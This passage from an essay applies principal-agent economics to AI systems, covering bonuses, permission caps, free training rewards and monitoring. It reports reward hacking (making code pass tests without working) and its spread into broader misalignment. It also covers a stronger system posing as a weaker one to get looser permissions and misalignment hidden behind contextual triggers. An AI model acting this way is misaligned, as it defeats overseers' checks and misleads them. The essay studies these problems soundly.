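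*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) reports a similar result from 240 runs with two models and 60 personal-assistant tasks. Wording intended to motivate the models had no detectable effect on their success (p = 0.62). Allocating resources such as computation according to the task raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

Su counts such an allocation as an incentive if it depends on verified results and the system takes it into account when deciding how to act. But the experiment doesn't show that the models worked harder to earn resources. More resources may improve results without increasing motivation, just as better equipment may help a nurse get better results without caring more about her patients. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect of wording. The paper is inconsistent about its evidence, since its statement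 of scope says its empirical claims come from a simulation.

Asking a model about its motives is not a reliable way to learn them. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) studied models in auctions where a bidder does best to bid exactly what the item is worth to it. A change to the instructions that concerned opponents' beliefs raised the share of plans that discussed opponents from 27.8% to 42.7%, but moved the average bid $0.76 further from the right one. Giving the models a risk-averse persona raised their talk of risk by 70 percentage points and the average error by $1.51. Across the changes tested, shifts in the models' language did not track shifts in their bids. A model instructed to be devoted to patients might therefore talk like a devoted nurse but not do the work a devoted nurse would do.

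A more direct test would vary the reward and measure costly behaviour. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) does this by varying the share of a joint return that each agent keeps and testing whether the agent acts only when economic theory predicts that acting is worth its cost.

The table compares what the earlier results require with what these studies provide.

| What the principal needs to know | Where it matters | Evidence on current AI systems |
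|---|---|---|
| Average motivation | The best single bonus | Models prefer some tasks to others, but no study here measures this on the same scale as a reward |
| Spread of motivation | The loss from offering one contract; the value of selection | Leading models prefer similar tasks, which need not mean that they serve a user's goals equally well |
| Lower limit of motivation | Worst-case contracts | None of these studies establishes one |
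| Correlation with ability | Selection and menus | Preferences become stronger and more coherent with capability, but not necessarily closer to what users want |
| Response to reward | Bonuses and crowding out | Promises in a prompt have no detectable effect, while rewards in training change behaviour |

The same spread of motivation can also be riskier with AI. A hospital with a hundred nurses can expect their average motivation to be close to the average for the profession, but if a company runs a hundred copies of one model with the same instructions, they may all share the same fault. The formula for the single bonus would give the company the same expected payoff as the hospital, but with far more risk.

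### When preferences and capabilities are both unknown

In Bergemann and colleagues' framework, a designer can reward an AI system's actions or forbid them. Some of their main examples are about permissions, which can limit what a system does even if it doesn't respond to rewards.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to modify its software. The right change, x, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 (leave the program alone) and 1 (rewrite it). The agent can see x, but the company can't. (The software example and its numbers are invented, but the formulas come from the paper.) If the agent makes a change of size a, the company loses

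(a − x)²,

so a large error costs disproportionately more than a small one. The agent behaves as if its own loss were

(a − x − β)²,

where β is its bias. Left alone, it makes a change of x + β, which is too large by β. Bias is not the same as low motivation. A nurse with a low θ does too little of what the hospital wants, whereas a biased agent may work hard towards something slightly different.

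The company can cap the size of the change. If the bias β is 0.2, the best cap is 0.8, which takes effect whenever the right change is larger than 0.6. The agent still does too much when the right change is between 0.6 and 0.8, and now does too little when it is between 0.8 and 1. These errors balance because 0.8 is midway between 0.6 and 1. The cap reduces the company's average loss from 0.04 to 0.029. In general, the best cap is 1 − β for any bias up to one half.

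Systems also differ in capability, which here means the largest change they can make. A more capable system can do anything a less capable one can, so it could pass for a less capable system, but not the reverse, because a system can't demonstrate an ability it lacks. Suppose the two kinds are equally common and the less capable systems can make changes of at most 0.8.

| Case | Bias (weaker, stronger) | Best caps if the company can see which system it has | Best caps if it cannot |
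|---|---|---|---|
| More capable systems are less biased | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.9 |
| More capable systems are more biased | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.71 for both |

In the first case, the company loses nothing by not knowing which system it has. It offers a cap of 0.9 to any system that can demonstrate the higher capability and 0.6 to the rest. Both systems prefer the looser cap, but only the stronger one can qualify for it.

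In the second case, the company wants to give the stronger system the tighter cap, but that system could present itself as the weaker one to get the looser cap. To prevent this, the company must give the stronger system a cap at least as loose as the weaker one's, so it does best to set a single cap. The menu of bonuses for nurses failed because of the same kind of conflict. With a single cap, the company's average loss is about a tenth higher than if it could tell the systems apart.

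If bias first rises with capability and then falls, the best policy is to put systems of intermediate capability under the same cap and give more freedom to those that can demonstrate very high capability.

These results assume that the designer knows how bias varies with capability, even though it cannot see a particular system's capability. *AI Revealed Preferences* does not establish that relationship, because a stronger preference can be for or against what the designer wants. A company that wrongly believed stronger preferences favored what it wants would give its loosest permissions to its most biased systems.

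### Average bias and certainty about it

Now suppose that every system is equally capable and only its bias is unknown. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a single cap is then at least as good as any menu of permissions. If no possible bias exceeds the cap, the best one is

1 − √(m² + σ²),

where m is now the average bias and σ² its variance. The single bonus for nurses depended only on average motivation, but this cap also depends on the spread, because large errors are so costly.

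A developer can therefore justify looser permissions by reducing the average bias or by making the bias more predictable. When choosing the cap, a lower average bias can offset greater uncertainty. For example, the cap should be 0.7 for an average bias of 0.3 with no uncertainty, and also for an average bias of 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.18.

Lowering the system's average bias and reducing uncertainty about that bias are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. When average bias is low, the company gives the system more freedom, so it gains more from being sure that the freedom is safe. The table shows the company's average loss under the best cap. In the uncertain cases, the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 above or below its average.

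| Average bias | Bias uncertain | Bias always equal to the average | Bias uncertain, but the company learns it before setting the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0154 | 0.0087 | 0.0147 |
| 0.3 | 0.0549 | 0.0540 | 0.0520 |
| 0.4 | 0.0726 | 0.0747 | 0.0687 |

A training method that always produced exactly the average bias would reduce the loss by 0.0068 when that average is 0.1 and by only 0.0009 when it is 0.3. When it is 0.4, the method would slightly increase the loss. The cap already limits the damage from the most biased systems, so the company gains more from the chance of a less biased system than it loses from the chance of a more biased one.

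Bergemann and colleagues describe low variance as interpretability, and say that testing a model's behaviour or examining its internal workings can contribute to it. The last column suggests caution about this description. A company that inspects a system may revise its estimate of the bias up or down, and can then adjust the cap. The information cannot make the company worse off if the company uses it properly. In this example, inspection also saves more when average bias is high (0.0029 when the average is 0.3, but only 0.0008 when it is 0.1). The complementarity result therefore applies more to training methods with predictable results than to inspecting a system that already exists.

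### Rewards that cost nothing

The bonus was kept low because the hospital had to pay it, but a reward in training is only a number. Bergemann and colleagues assume that raising this reward need not cost money, and they leave it out of human welfare. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) likewise assumes that the designer's only aim is to maximize the user's welfare, without subtracting the reward.

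If the bonus were free in the 2005 model, the hospital's payoff would be

π(b + θ) − w,

which rises with the bonus until effort reaches its maximum, however motivated the agent is. The original reason for a low-powered contract therefore disappears. This is an inference from Besley and Ghatak's model, not a result in either of the AI papers, and it applies only to rewards that really are free. If a company rewarded a system with extra computing time, it would again have a reason to economize.

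A company may also have to pay for the effort, because longer computation costs money. Suppose the reward costs the company nothing but effort e costs it e²/2. The best reward is then π − θ, twice the bonus in the 2005 formula. In the running example, it is 0.6 for an agent with θ = 0 and 0.4 for one with θ = 0.2. The motivated agent still gets a smaller reward, but only because a larger one would lead it to waste computation.

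An example from Wang and colleagues shows why a designer might exaggerate a free reward. A model initially gives a politically left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral answer 10% of the time. A user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral answer at 2. Training penalizes the model for moving far from its original behaviour, to preserve its fluency. If the designer uses the user's own values as rewards, the model gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time, and the user gets an average of 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3, the model gives the neutral answer 69% of the time, and the user gets an average of 1.69.

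Wang and colleagues prove that, if rewards must lie between zero and an upper limit, the designer should give the maximum to every response above a certain quality and nothing to those below it. With two possible answers, the neutral one always gets the maximum, even if the model already gave it nine times out of ten. The model's initial disposition therefore doesn't affect the best reward in this case, although a nurse's motivation would have lowered her bonus. In tests that used GPT-4 as the judge, the method won or tied more than 66% of comparisons on average against each alternative.

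Free rewards would also help with the biased software agent. If the company knows the agent's bias, β, it can subtract 2β from the reward for each unit of change, and the agent will make the right change. If it knows only the average bias, m, it can subtract 2m. The average loss is then σ², the variance of the bias, so it depends on the company's uncertainty about the bias but not on m. With an average bias of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the loss is 0.01, compared with 0.055 under the best cap. Letting the agent choose from a menu of such penalties would not help, because the most biased agent would gain most from choosing a small one.

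Bergemann and colleagues have a stronger result for several agents, which they describe as a benchmark. If each type of agent has different beliefs about the others, a designer who can offer unlimited free rewards can achieve any outcome the agents are able to carry out. This depends on the agents responding exactly as the theory assumes.

A powerful reward can also do harm if the wrong party controls it. In another example, a weaker system monitors a stronger one and knows its bias. If the monitor can design the rewards, it completely replaces the stronger system's bias with its own. Suppose the monitor has a bias of 0.1, while the stronger system has a bias of 0.3 with some probability and none otherwise. If that probability is below about 9%, people do best to let the monitor only approve or reject the use of the stronger system. Between 9% and 12%, they do best to let it set permissions,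 and above 12%, to let it design rewards. There is also a restricted set of reward schemes that leads any monitor to correct the stronger system properly, as long as people know an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

Mismeasurement remains a good reason to limit rewards. A model can get a high reward in a way the designer did not intend, for instance by making a program pass its tests without making it work. This is called reward hacking. Wang and colleagues cap the reward because a very large one can push a model into incoherent answers that score well. The problem is what the reward measures, as with the nurse who earns a bonus for charts and neglects her patients. It exists even when the designer gives up nothing to provide the reward. Better measurement can therefore be an alternative to a weaker reward. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and others in which reward hacking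 fell when a second model criticized the first one's work before a judge assigned the reward.

### When training changes the agent

In the 2005 model, a bonus changes how hard the nurse works but not what she cares about. If an AI's preferences are whatever its training reinforced, the reward helps create them. In this respect, the reward is less like a bonus than like the spending to shape workers' identity that Akerlof and Kranton describe. The designer then has to ask both what disposition a reward will produce and how large it should be for an agent with a given disposition.

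The effects can spread well beyond the rewarded task. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which training on simple ways of gaming a task increased more serious tampering with rewards later. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, examines the same question in the kind of reinforcement learning that companies use to make their products. According to Su's summary, the evidence from production training shows that reward hacking learned in one setting generalizes to broader misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intend.

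How training is framed also seems to matter. In inoculation prompting, developers instruct a model to misbehave during training, and two papers report that it behaves better afterwards. The model may be learning to follow an instruction that will later be absent, rather than to misbehave in general. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model might then behave well in most settings but misbehave when something in the context resembles its training.

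The effects of reinforcement learning resemble crowding out in two ways. An incentive can affect behaviour it was not meant for, and the effect can depend on what accompanies the incentive, as it may have done with the fines for late parents. But in Bénabou and Tirole's 2003 model, a bonus discourages the agent because she infers something from the principal's decision to offer it, whereas reinforcement learning changes an AI system directly, whether or not the system infers anything about its developers.

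A model that learns reward hacking does not necessarily lose any motivation it already had. It may have learned a new bad habit because the reward measured the wrong thing. If so, the model might learn the habit more slowly from a smaller reward for the same behaviour, but it would not learn it at all from a more accurate reward. The findings are therefore a stronger argument for checking what a reward reinforces than for making every reward small.

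The human evidence doesn't settle the comparison either. For example, *Hiring Intrinsically Motivated Agents* (2025) reports results consistent with crowding out, but from only 20 workers.

Tian's *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) extends Bergemann and colleagues' approach to agents whose hidden objectives can change over time. The model separates what a system can do from what its designer authorizes it to do, and lets the designer revise the authorization as evidence arrives. The prospect of more freedom can then reward good behaviour now. That incentive works only if the system's behaviour responds to future permissions, and showing that it does is no easier than showing that it responds to pay. But the designer can still restrict a system after finding that its behaviour has changed, whether or not the system anticipates this.

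### Using the models as guides

*Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) argues that agency theory can help organizations adopt language models, because an organization choosing a model cannot see how well aligned it is. The paper treats standard tests of a model's behaviour as a form of screening, and compares model cards, which describe a model's properties, to the signals job applicants send. These comparisons don't require a model to want anything. An employer who checks references also learns something useful without knowing exactly what motivates the applicant.

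Bergemann and colleagues defend the economic approach similarly. An auctioneer can design a good auction without understanding how bidders' brains work, and a designer may be able to influence an AI system without understanding its internal workings. This argument is reasonable when the designer has seen how the system responds to the rules in question. Auctioneers have a lot of experience with how people bid, but the experiments in *Engineering Simplicity* show that instructions can change a model's bids in unexpected ways.

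In the nurse model, the nurse's θ stays the same throughout her shift, but an AI system may not have a single type. If the system's preferences change with the prompt, a test under one set of instructions may be a poor guide to its behaviour under another. The designer would then need to know how θ varies across prompts, many of which are written by users.

LaCroix raises a different objection, that calling a system aligned makes no sense without saying for whom. Developers, users and the people a system affects may want different things, so a system can serve its principal perfectly and still harm others. The earlier models contain a simple version of this problem, since patients would want a larger bonus than the hospital chooses to pay. Unlike the patients and the hospital, the people affected by an AI system may disagree about what counts as success.

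These objections weaken the bonus formulas most, because those formulas need a value of θ and a predictable response to reward. They weaken the results about permissions less, because a cap that the company can enforce limits a system's actions whatever its motives. Bergemann and colleagues call their examples deliberately stylized, and a cap of 0.71 is not advice about real software. But the models do give a company a reason to check whether its most capable systems are also the least biased before it gives them the most freedom.
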